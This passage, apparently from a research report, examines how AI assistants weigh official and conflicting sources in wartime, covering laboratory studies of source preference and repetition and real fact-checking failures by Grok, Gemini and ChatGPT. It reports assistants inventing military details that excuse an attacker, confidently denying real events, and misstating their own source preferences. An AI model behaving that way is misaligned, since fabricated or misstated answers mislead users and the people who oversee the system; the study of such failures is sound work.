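| Training data | No | With the next model, often months later | The developer, by filtering; a state, by publishing more |
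| Later training | No | After another round of training | The developer, or a regulator |
| Retrieval | Often, if the answer links to its sources | Usually within days, if the search covers the page that carries it | The search provider or the operator |
| System prompt | Only if the company publishes it | As soon as someone edits the prompt, or a named source corrects itself | The developer or operator, sometimes one employee |
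| Government-built assistant | Yes, from its name | When officials update its data | The agency that runs it |
| Purchasing rules | No | When the vendor changes the model or its prompt | The government, as customer |

The routes that best hide a claim's official origin are also mostly the slowest to correct. Someone who asks AIFA about a rumour knows that a regulator is answering, but a general assistant without search may repeat a ministry's wording with no sign of where it came from. Waight and colleagues compare this process to laundering.

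Suppose a government issues a false denial on day 0 and corrects it on day 12, roughly as Bahrain did over the Patriot missile. One developer stops collecting training text on day 5, releases the model on day 150 and replaces it on day 515. Another company runs an assistant that searches the web for every question.

| Day | Model with training text up to day 5 | Assistant that searches live |
|---|---|---|
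| 0 | Not yet released | Finds the denial, and the accusation if anyone has published it |
| 5 | Training text includes the denial and its copies | Finds the denial and any early doubts |
| 12 | No change | Can find the correction, alongside many copies of the denial |
| 150 | Reaches the public and may repeat the denial | Probably finds the correction first, if news outlets covered it |
| 515 | Gives way to a newer model | Same as on day 150 |

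The first model's training data doesn't include the correction. The model starts answering the public's questions 138 days after the government withdrew the denial and can repeat the denial for another year. The searching assistant is wrong for about 12 days, plus however long the search engine takes to pick up the new page. During those 12 days it may do no better than the first model would have done, because there is no correction to find. But it can also find a report like the one by the Middlebury researchers before the government admits anything.

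Many assistants combine the two and search only when a question seems to need it. Such an assistant may look up the explosion on day 3 because it is news. By day 300 it may treat the explosion as history and answer from the model's memory, which in this example stops at day 5. The operator could avoid this by having the assistant search for every question about a war, though answers would be somewhat slower and more expensive.

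The replacement model's training text will include the correction, but not necessarily as often as the denial. If 100 sites copied the denial and 20 reported the correction, the text would contain the false version five times as often. A developer could reduce the imbalance by removing duplicate pages, though this works less well when each site has slightly reworded the ministry's statement.

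## Which source models believe when sources conflict

Suppose an assistant searches the web on day 12 of that example and finds both the ministry's denial and its correction. This is a knowledge conflict, in which a model has to write one answer from two texts that state incompatible facts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how much the name attached to each text affects the model's answer. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from four families: Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3.

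### A test with invented facts and invented sources

The researchers wanted facts that could not have been in any model's training data, so they took descriptions of 373 invented people, buildings, organisations and other things from an existing dataset. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to an equally plausible alternative, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions.

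They also invented the sources, which were government agencies (such as the civil registry of a made-up town), newspapers (with names like "The [town] Herald"), social media users (such as @GrantedMortal7505), and private individuals (such as Matthew Chen).

Each model saw two tables that differed in one detail, a question about that detail, and two possible answers, A and B. The researchers didn't ask for a written reply. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each letter, scaled so that the two added up to 1. They did this first without sources and then with a source on each table, and subtracted:

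SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Source preference (SP) is the change in the probability of a model's answer when the researchers add sources to two conflicting tables. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. The researchers then credit A's table to a civil registry and B's to a social media user, and the probability of A rises to 0.80. SP is 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30, a shift of 30 percentage points towards the registry. A negative SP would mean a shift towards the user. "Preference" means only this shift, and the researchers say they don't attribute opinions to the models.

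The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer for its position. For example, a model might give the first table a probability of 0.90 whatever it contains. Naming the registry as the source could then add at most 0.10 if its table comes first, but as much as 0.90 if it comes second. A test in one order could therefore make the same preference look tiny or huge, and averaging the two orders evens this out. Even after averaging, models with a stronger position bias showed weaker source preferences, so the researchers think their figures may be too low.

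### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Among the types of source, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users.

Schuster and colleagues measured agreement between the models with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. To calculate it, you add up the ranks that each kind of source received. If 13 models all agreed, the four totals would be 13, 26, 39 and 52. If their rankings cancelled out, every total would be 32.5. W is the sum of the squared distances from 32.5, divided by the largest possible sum, 845. The average W was 0.74, which is high for models from four different developers.

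Models also tended to follow the newspaper with the larger circulation and the account with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference.

Forcing a model to choose between A and B might create preferences it wouldn't otherwise show, so the researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This was arguably the best answer, since both versions were equally plausible. But when the sources were named, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less, and the other four gave it between 40% and 56%. Eleven models still ranked the sources in the same order as before.

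The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, with no conflicting facts to settle. They made 15 such comparisons for each of 13 models, 195 in all. In 139 of them, the model stated the same preference it had shown in practice, but more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite preference. An operator who asks an assistant which sources it trusts may therefore get a misleading answer.

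### Repeating a claim can reverse the order

Schuster and colleagues then paired one government table with a conflicting social media claim that appeared more than once or had more than one backer.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
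| One table credited to two users | 6.2 points |

In the first two settings, every model switched to the social media version. In the third, which had two backers but no repeated text, they kept to the government's version. Repetition therefore mattered far more than the number of people behind the claim. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore their original ranking of the sources.

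Repetition worked against the government in this experiment, but in a war it would often help the government, because news sites widely copy a ministry's denial.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by further training Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest of the 13 models. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities after seeing a table twice as the original, kept frozen, gave after seeing it once. A smaller part of the training rewarded the copy for matching the original when nothing was repeated. They trained it with newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users, which this training had not included.

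Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government agency's claim conflicted with an unsourced one. It also weakened the preference for the government when neither claim was repeated, from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of the original. When the conflicting claim came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, while the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The method roughly preserves a model's initial ranking of sources, so a model that already trusted ministries too much would continue to do so.

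Another approach is to tell the model where the copies came from. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, each supported by one or more news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
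|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note reliably, though it did less well with rewritten copies. When told that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36% of the claims. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, which is reasonable because they had only the reports to go on.

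The two studies' results conflict on why repetition works. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims, whereas Schuster and colleagues found that one user's repeated table was nearly as effective as two users' tables. This may be because models behave differently when they choose between two answers than when they judge one claim. Either way, removing copies before the model reads them should help, and it did in tests by Metales and colleagues. However, a detector that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles an AI model had reworded.

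### From a civil registry to a defence ministry

It makes sense to believe a civil registry over an anonymous account about a stranger's date of birth. The agencies in *Whose Facts Win?* were record-keepers of this kind, with no stake in the answer, and the models had no photographs, video or other evidence to weigh against their claims. A ministry that denies losing a fighter jet does have a stake, and outsiders may have pictures of the wreckage. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would favor such a ministry over other sources in the same way.

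Schuster and colleagues write that no ranking of sources is perfect for every context, and that outside interests can capture institutions. They tested the models only in English, with multiple-choice questions, and didn't let them reason step by step. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Some models adjust their trust in a source to the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 models chose between research papers with equivalent content but different publishers' names. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because they cover everything. In principle, a model that adjusts its trust by subject could believe a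 ministry on its pension rules and doubt its casualty figures.

Khan and colleagues also found that source names could outweigh the content of a news story, and that telling models to ignore the source was largely ineffective. The effect varied with how the name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its X handle. The researchers warn that impostors could exploit a model's reliance on how a name looks. Russia's GFCN, whose initials closely resemble the IFCN's, would be an obvious case to test.

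### Reliable outlets and "verified" answers

Telling reliable news sites from unreliable ones is harder than telling a registry from a social media account. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, on this task using 132 real news sites. They asked each model questions with numerical answers, then told it that a particular site gave a certain figure, which was either correct or off by a factor of two or three, and asked again.

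A model that weighs sources well should change its answer more when the site is more reliable. The correlation between site reliability and how much a model changed its answer was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model tested, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. GPT-5 kept an initially correct answer against a false claim 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5, but its correlation was hardly higher (0.032 against 0.026). Newer models seem to have become better at spotting wrong numbers without becoming much better at judging the sources that supplied them.

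Part of the problem was that the models' answers didn't fully reflect their ability to judge a site's reliability. When asked to rate a site before answering, they gave ratings that matched expert ratings moderately well (0.41), and their answers then followed their own ratings much more closely than they otherwise did (0.46). Telling models to consider reliability first is therefore an easy improvement, but far from a complete fix.

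Calling a source "verified" can have a much larger effect than naming it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a short note attributing a particular wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the eight, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model otherwise got right. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the word "verified" had the most.

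Most of the models accepted the same wrong answer less often when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. In three open-weight model families, Kumar and Chopra found separate patterns of internal activity for endorsement by a source and endorsement by a user. Removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, far more than removing the user pattern did. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it just as willing to accept a false claim from a search result.

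This is the closest experiment to an order to defer, such as a system prompt that tells a model to treat official statements as verified. It differs in that the note was part of the question and the "source" had no name, let alone a government's. But it suggests that an operator could do real damage just by calling official statements "verified", a word Malaysia's AIFA already uses for the official information it offers.

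### Rival states' claims

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tests models on disputes between real governments. The researchers asked four older models, including GPT-4o, 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked in the languages of the rival claimants and gave the models articles from state media.

When the software retrieved articles only from the country whose language the question was in, the models' answers moved towards that country's claim, so people asking in different languages could get different answers. The effect was strongest for English-language articles, which governments mostly aim at foreign readers. Mixing the state media of all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but those answers matched the ground truth least often.

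Retrieving Wikipedia articles improved the score in seven of eight settings, while retrieving state media lowered it in eight of 16 and raised it in two. The test used Wikipedia as its ground truth, so the improvement with Wikipedia is unsurprising and the drop with state media is more informative.

Mixing both sides' media doesn't guarantee balance either. The researchers compared about 216,000 English articles published from 2013 to 2025 by Russian state-controlled outlets with about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles describe Crimea as having "rejoined" Russia, and the Ukrainian ones say Russia annexed it. Repetition can sway models, so a system that draws freely on such a pool could favour Russia's version simply because it has more text. Commercial assistants already rely on state media in some languages. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that, in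 16 countries, AI systems answering in the national language cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic.

A country's name can change a model's answer even when nobody disputes the facts. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law in its treatment of another, then swapped the two countries' names. Seven recent open-weight models classified the act, rated its severity and argued each side's case. An AI judge scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the two countries.

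For countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, the models' average scores ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. Every model scored higher on these countries than on invented or uncontested ones, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. Some of the gap arose because a model refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. The experiment shows that the models treat countries unevenly, but it did not test whether they take one government's word over another's.

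Models can also defer too little. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI through 90 conversations about armed conflicts. In some, the user pressed for "balance" on matters where international courts had already assigned responsibility, and five of the nine configurations failed in 80% to 100% of those cases. Failure rates across all scenarios ranged from 6% to 47%, so an aid agency's choice of model could matter a good deal.

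### Discounting an interested party

Careful readers trust a ministry less about its own conduct than about routine facts such as its opening hours. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models make this adjustment. In one experiment, someone recommended a financial product, a property or a medical treatment, and the researchers varied how close that person was to the listener and how much they earned from the recommendation, from nothing to $1,000.

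Models that answered directly discounted the advice much as people do, with a correlation above 0.9. Models that reason at length before answering followed the human pattern less closely (0.64 to 0.87). The researchers then gave models transcripts of 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, and the match with a rational listener's judgements fell below 0.2. The match improved substantially when the prompt drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives. Wartime statements seldom spell out who benefits, so models may miss the motives behind them too.

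*Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) found the same weakness in business software. Seven models from four providers had to decide whether a sales lead was worth pursuing. The company's records showed that it wasn't, but a sales representative with an incentive to be optimistic had written that it was. The representative's claim misled the models in 87% to 97% of cases, and larger models and models that reasoned explicitly did no better. A ministry's denial that conflicts with the ministry's own records would pose a similar problem.

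*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises a study that includes the newest models in any of these tests. Loi had six AI systems, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the strength of short political arguments attributed to different sources, 2,976 ratings in all. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument 0.64 out of 1 when College Republicans had signed it and 0.36 when CODEPINK, an antiwar group, had. For a civil-rights argument, the two signatures made almost no difference (0.72 and 0.74). A fixed bias towards one group can't explain that pattern. Loi thinks the models were partly rating how well the argument fitted its supposed author, rather than how strong it was.

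Loi doesn't conclude that models should ignore sources. He argues that when readers can't check a claim, the speaker's interests are evidence, and a statement that goes against those interests deserves extra weight. General Chauhan's admission that India had lost jets is an example. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned this way in one of Loi's earlier trials, when it raised its rating of an argument for looser borrowing limits because the argument was attributed to a fiscal conservative. The larger study couldn't test for this effect because it had no ratings of unsigned arguments for comparison.

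Outside investigators have to persuade by showing their method, and models respond to that. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace chat in which four sources offered conflicting estimates. They scored each model's estimate from 0, if it followed the majority, to 1, if it followed a lone dissenter. A dissenter who only stated a figure had little influence, but one who described a sound method and gave valid statistics moved Claude Opus 4.5's score to 0.68.

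That should help an analysis like the Middlebury researchers' work on the Bahrain explosion, which contradicted two governments. But Opus 4.5 still moved to 0.67 when the dissenter's statistics were impossible. One figure, from a sample of 2,400, was reported with a precision that would have required a sample of millions. Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time it was shown that claim by itself and asked to review it. A checklist naming the exact errors to look for lowered its trust in the impossible figures by 0.39, but also lowered its trust in the valid ones by 0.18. A forged damage assessment with precise-looking numbers could therefore sway an assistant about as much as a genuine one.

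## AI assistants as fact-checkers in recent wars

Most of the laboratory tests gave models written claims, but in wartime people often want to know whether a video is real. X users can tag Grok under a post and get a public reply within seconds. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. On 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Five days later Musk, who owns X, encouraged users to fact-check any post with Grok.

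Grok's general record is better than its wartime one. Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts, and Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). But the questions were mostly from peacetime. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, studied a sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, with the sample ending on the first day of the Iran war. Only 5% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether a picture or video was genuine. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, so most users could not tell whether a verdict rested on an official statement.

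Researchers have measured some causes of wartime error much better than others.

| Cause of error | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Misidentified picture or video | Grok's error rate on one video; otherwise lists of mistakes |
| No reliable report yet | How often searches fail on ordinary news, not war news |
| State propaganda repeated | Failure rates on selected false stories |
| Official denial passed on as fact | Nothing |
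| True official statement rejected | Nothing beyond single exchanges |

### Misidentified pictures and videos

In May 2025, the Indian unit was most reliable when it traced pictures to earlier copies. Grok made conspicuous mistakes at the same task. It identified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, according to Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict*. Chowdhury (2025), in *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted*, reports that Grok also mistook a video-game dogfight for real combat and a Chilean wildfire for an Indian attack on the city of Sialkot. However, Chowdhury found many of its checks accurate. Nobody counted the right and wrong answers, so there is no error rate for that conflict.

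*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), provides a narrow count from the war between Israel and Iran the following month. Researchers collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June, then used another model, GPT-4.1, to pick out the nearly 130,000 about the conflict.

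Their error rate comes from a single AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a community note (a correction that X users write and rate) appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The figure is 34% if it includes replies that said the damage was at another airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Once the note was up, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though some replies still called the footage real.

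One fake video is too small a sample to represent 130,000 posts, and Grok handled other claims well. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the rumour. PIB Fact Check has no equivalent label for unproven claims.

During the 2026 war, corrections did not always change an AI assistant's answer. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, Grok said that a real video of fire running along the city's drainage canals showed a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway. RTÉ reports that Grok repeated this answer after users had added notes, and again after X's head of product told it to revise its understanding.

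The language of a question can also change the answer. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, by the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh, describes an AI-generated clip of missiles raining down. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic.

Other assistants make such mistakes too. In the first five months of its trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, several of them about the Iran war. ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier, and placed a fire in Glasgow on a named street in Tel Aviv. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate. It also asked only about claims its reporters had already chosen to check, which are probably harder than the average question.

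### Too few reports, or the wrong ones

woborders.blog's *Worse than useless* (2026) records an exchange with Google's Gemini 3 on 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab school strike. The blogger asked Gemini to search Persian and Arabic news for details. Gemini described a naval missile base beside the school, with underground tunnels and up to 3,000 troops. Minab is landlocked, the coordinates Gemini gave seemed to fall in an orchard, and the blogger found no source for the tunnels. When the blogger asked for satellite pictures, Gemini gave links to the Associated Press and the *New York Times* that were broken or did not show what it had described.

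Each time the user asked for more detail, the assistant invented more, including an explanation that the school had collapsed in the blast from a precise strike on the base's gate. This is one user's experience, reported on a personal blog, but it shows how an assistant can fill a gap in the news with a version of events that happens to excuse the attacker.

AI assistants can also repeat real news reports that are wrong. In June 2025 a story spread that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and secretly flown military aid to Iran. Britain's *Telegraph* and an Australian news site carried it. Cargolux, the Luxembourg airline in the story's screenshots, denied it, and the flight-tracking service Flightradar24 confirmed that no Cargolux plane had entered Iranian airspace. Talbot and Olson (2025) reported in *AI False Claims Monitor* that six of 11 chatbots still repeated the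 story as fact six days after it first appeared. Cargolux had an interest in denying the story, and a Chinese state airline owns a minority share of the company, but the denial was correct.

The best measurement of search failures comes from peacetime. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots from 9 to 22 February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports in six regional services. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 (about 12%) were wrong. In 38.8% of the errors the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7% it answered from a different source with different facts. When a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always answered correctly.

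Accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, almost ten points below the next-lowest service, because the chatbots often fell back on English pages. Someone asking in Hindi about a clash with Pakistan might therefore get an answer based on the wrong reports. But the test can't show what assistants do when no reliable report exists, because a BBC article contained the answer to every question. The test also ended six days before the Iran war began.

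### Audits of propaganda and news answers

NewsGuard regularly asks the leading chatbots about false claims spreading online. In June 2025, NewsGuard's Talbot and Olson collected 330 answers from 11 chatbots on topics that included the Israel-Iran war, the US budget bill and Moldova's elections. They counted 94 answers with false information (28%), 38 with no real answer (12%) and 198 that refuted the claim (60%).

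NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots gave false information in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. By January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The claims tested changed between audits, so the changes in the rate may reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the quality of the chatbots. Rates also varied widely between chatbots. Euronews reported that in August 2025 Claude gave false information in 10% of its answers and Perplexity in 47%.

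These figures are not the chance that an ordinary question gets a false answer, because NewsGuard picks false claims and often words its questions to mislead. In April 2026 it tested Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, on ten false stories about the Iran war from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* gives the error rate for each kind of prompt:

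| Prompt | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral question about the claim | 10% |
| Question that assumes the claim is true | 60% |
| Request to turn the claim into social media posts | 80% |

With ten claims, the first figure probably represents one wrong answer. The last measures whether a propagandist can get the chatbot's help, which is a real problem but a different one from misleading a reader who asks in good faith.

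NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in AI companies worrying about its results. It licenses its debunked claims, and *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) advertises a data feed meant to protect AI models from state falsehoods. This doesn't make NewsGuard's counts wrong, but it is a reason to look for an independent check.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in mid-July 2026, based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The test was only partly independent of NewsGuard, because NPR's reporters coded the 180 answers themselves but used NewsGuard's fact checks as the ground truth. The chatbots refuted the false story about three-quarters of the time, with muddled answers counted as failures. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a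 historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six corrected the question.

NPR also ran the questions through four search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" responses still gave useful context. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did, so poor sources may have contributed to the errors.

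Public broadcasters tested answers to general news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union in 2025. Journalists from 22 organisations judged more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, which took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. The 20% figure is the most comparable with the other studies. Broadcasters have an interest here too, since assistants that answer questions directly may take some of their audience.

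These tests all cover models that companies have replaced or are likely to replace soon. Full Fact used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, along with ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. The Stanford study used Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2026, but its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) lists ChatGPT-5.2, the same version as in January. NPR ran the most recent test, but it gave product names without versions. None of the tests lists GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5, which Loi included in his laboratory study. Newer models may well do better, particularly with pictures, but these tests can't show by how much.

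### Official statements, true and false

The clearest case of an AI assistant rejecting a true official statement came in March 2026, when rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. On 15 March he posted a video of himself ordering coffee. Grok told a user "It's AI-generated", according to NDTV, and gave as one reason that the post it was replying to called the clip advanced AI. Reuters verified the video's place and date, according to the AI Incident Database, and PolitiFact matched the café's interior to older pictures. A deepfake detection company found no sign of AI.

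Grok thus accepted an anonymous poster's claim over a government's, whereas the models in *Whose Facts Win?* did the opposite. NDTV also reported that Grok gave opposite answers about another Netanyahu video two days later, so a consistent distrust of Israel's government does not explain the error.

A day after the Minab strike, Grok also rejected a true Iranian report. In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, Chandra (2026) collected three conflicting answers about one video of the school. The first placed it in Peshawar, Pakistan, in 2014, and a follow-up denied any US-Israeli strike on an Iranian school. The second placed it in Kabul in 2021 and added that news of the strike came "only from Iranian state media". The third correctly placed it in Minab.

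Some caution about Iranian sources was sensible. Tuquero (2026), writing for PolitiFact, reports that Iran's embassy in Austria illustrated the strike with an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodied backpack. But when only an interested party has reported an event, that is a reason to call it unconfirmed, whereas Grok told users that the strike had not happened. By then a journalist had matched the building in the video to a location in Minab.

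Grok also gave correct answers about Minab while the false ones were circulating. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 147 replies that mentioned Factnameh on the first day of the war, and 560 by 8 April, many of them about the school. ASL19 publishes Factnameh, chose the examples it shows, and did not check how many of the replies were right. Still, the count suggests that independent checks published within hours reach users through an assistant.

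An assistant can also trust a statement because it looks official. In May 2025 a deepfake appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. According to Chowdhury, Grok told a user that the footage appeared to come from an official press conference and that its content matched official statements. DFRLab found a similar weakness a month later, when Grok told one user that an X account called Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military and told another that it was not.

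None of these studies records an assistant passing on a real official denial that evidence later overturned, but none was designed to look for one. The lack of such cases may be due more to the tests than to the assistants. NPR and NewsGuard took their false stories from Russia, China and Iran, so an assistant that accepted everything the US or Indian government announced could have scored well.

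The answer keys can also depend on official denials. Marchl and colleagues cite Central Command's denial as one reason for rejecting a claim that Iran had hit the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*. The pictures were also demonstrably old, so that verdict holds without the denial. But an auditor who had used Central Command's "LIE" post as the answer key for the Bahrain explosion would have marked a chatbot wrong for mentioning a Patriot missile.

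The closest thing to a test of AI assistants on an American official's claim is a magazine column. On 30 March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that US objectives in the war were exactly those Trump had set out on the first day. QOSHE's *4 AI chatbots tried to fact-check Rubio on Iran. They couldn't agree* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company column, reports that Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT gave four different answers. One question about one statement can't give an error rate, but the four answers show that a user's choice of assistant could decide whether Rubio's claim seemed to hold up.

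## Whose word an AI assistant should rely on

On 8 May 2025, someone in Amritsar and someone in Lahore could have asked the same AI assistant whether Pakistan had just shot down an Indian Rafale. Pakistan's military claimed to have shot down three, while Indian officials accused Pakistan of inventing victories. A developer decides in advance how its assistant handles such conflicting claims, even without writing a rule for them, by choosing the assistant's training text, search software and standing instructions.

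An AI developer could have its assistant rely on a fixed authority, such as the user's own government, an international body, independent fact-checkers or the majority of sources, or have it weigh the evidence each time.

### Four fixed authorities

If the assistant relied on the user's government, it would tell the person in Amritsar that the story was Pakistani propaganda and the person in Lahore that Pakistan had shot down three Rafales. At least one of them would be misinformed, and neither would know that the answer depended on where they lived. The developer would also have to decide which government to rely on for an Indian student in London or the residents of an occupied town.

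Some governments would probably welcome such a rule. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports on a ChatGPT planned for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI group whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global version there, adjusted to local law.

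For many questions, though, the user's own government is the right source. It sets the speed limit, pays the pension and knows whether the airport is open. If India and Pakistan have different speed limits, an assistant can correctly give users in each country a different answer. Relying on the user's government doesn't work for facts that are the same in every country, such as what happened to a particular aircraft.

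An international body would give both users the same answer, but often late. The World Health Organization took 103 days to revise its statement that Covid-19 was not airborne. The UN documented the killings in Bucha months after the bodies appeared. A warring government can also keep investigators out, and international bodies rarely investigate military losses. On 8 May, an assistant that relied on them would probably have had nothing to report about the Rafale.

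Independent fact-checkers work faster and publish their evidence. An Indian site and a Pakistani one traced the Moga photograph to the same 2021 crash, and agreement between organisations in rival countries is strong evidence. But Deutsche Welle wrongly rated a post about a lost Rafale false because two of the post's pictures were old. No fact-checker could visit the crash sites that week. Fact-checkers are most reliable on where a picture or quotation came from, so an assistant should use their work as evidence rather than adopt every verdict.

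The easiest rule to build into an assistant is to trust what most sources say, because models already tend to treat repeated claims as true. In war, though, the majority view mostly reflects which country has the bigger press. Someone searching in Hindi would find mostly Indian sources and someone searching in Urdu mostly Pakistani ones, so following the majority is close to trusting the user's own government.

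| Authority | What the two users would read | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| User's own government | Contradictory answers | Laws, public services, routine records |
| International body | The same answer, often months late | Events it has investigated |
| Independent fact-checkers | The same answer, if the assistant uses the same ones for both | Origins of pictures, documents and quotations |
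| Majority of sources | Whatever dominates in their language | Facts nobody disputes |
| No fixed authority, evidence weighed each time | The same answer, sometimes "not known" | Disputes in which a government is a party |

Weighing evidence is the only option in the table that treats a government's statements about itself differently from its statements about routine matters such as speed limits. It is also the hardest option to do well, and it needs a method.

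### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, is used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. The change depends on how much more often the evidence would appear if the claim were true than if it were false. The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule.

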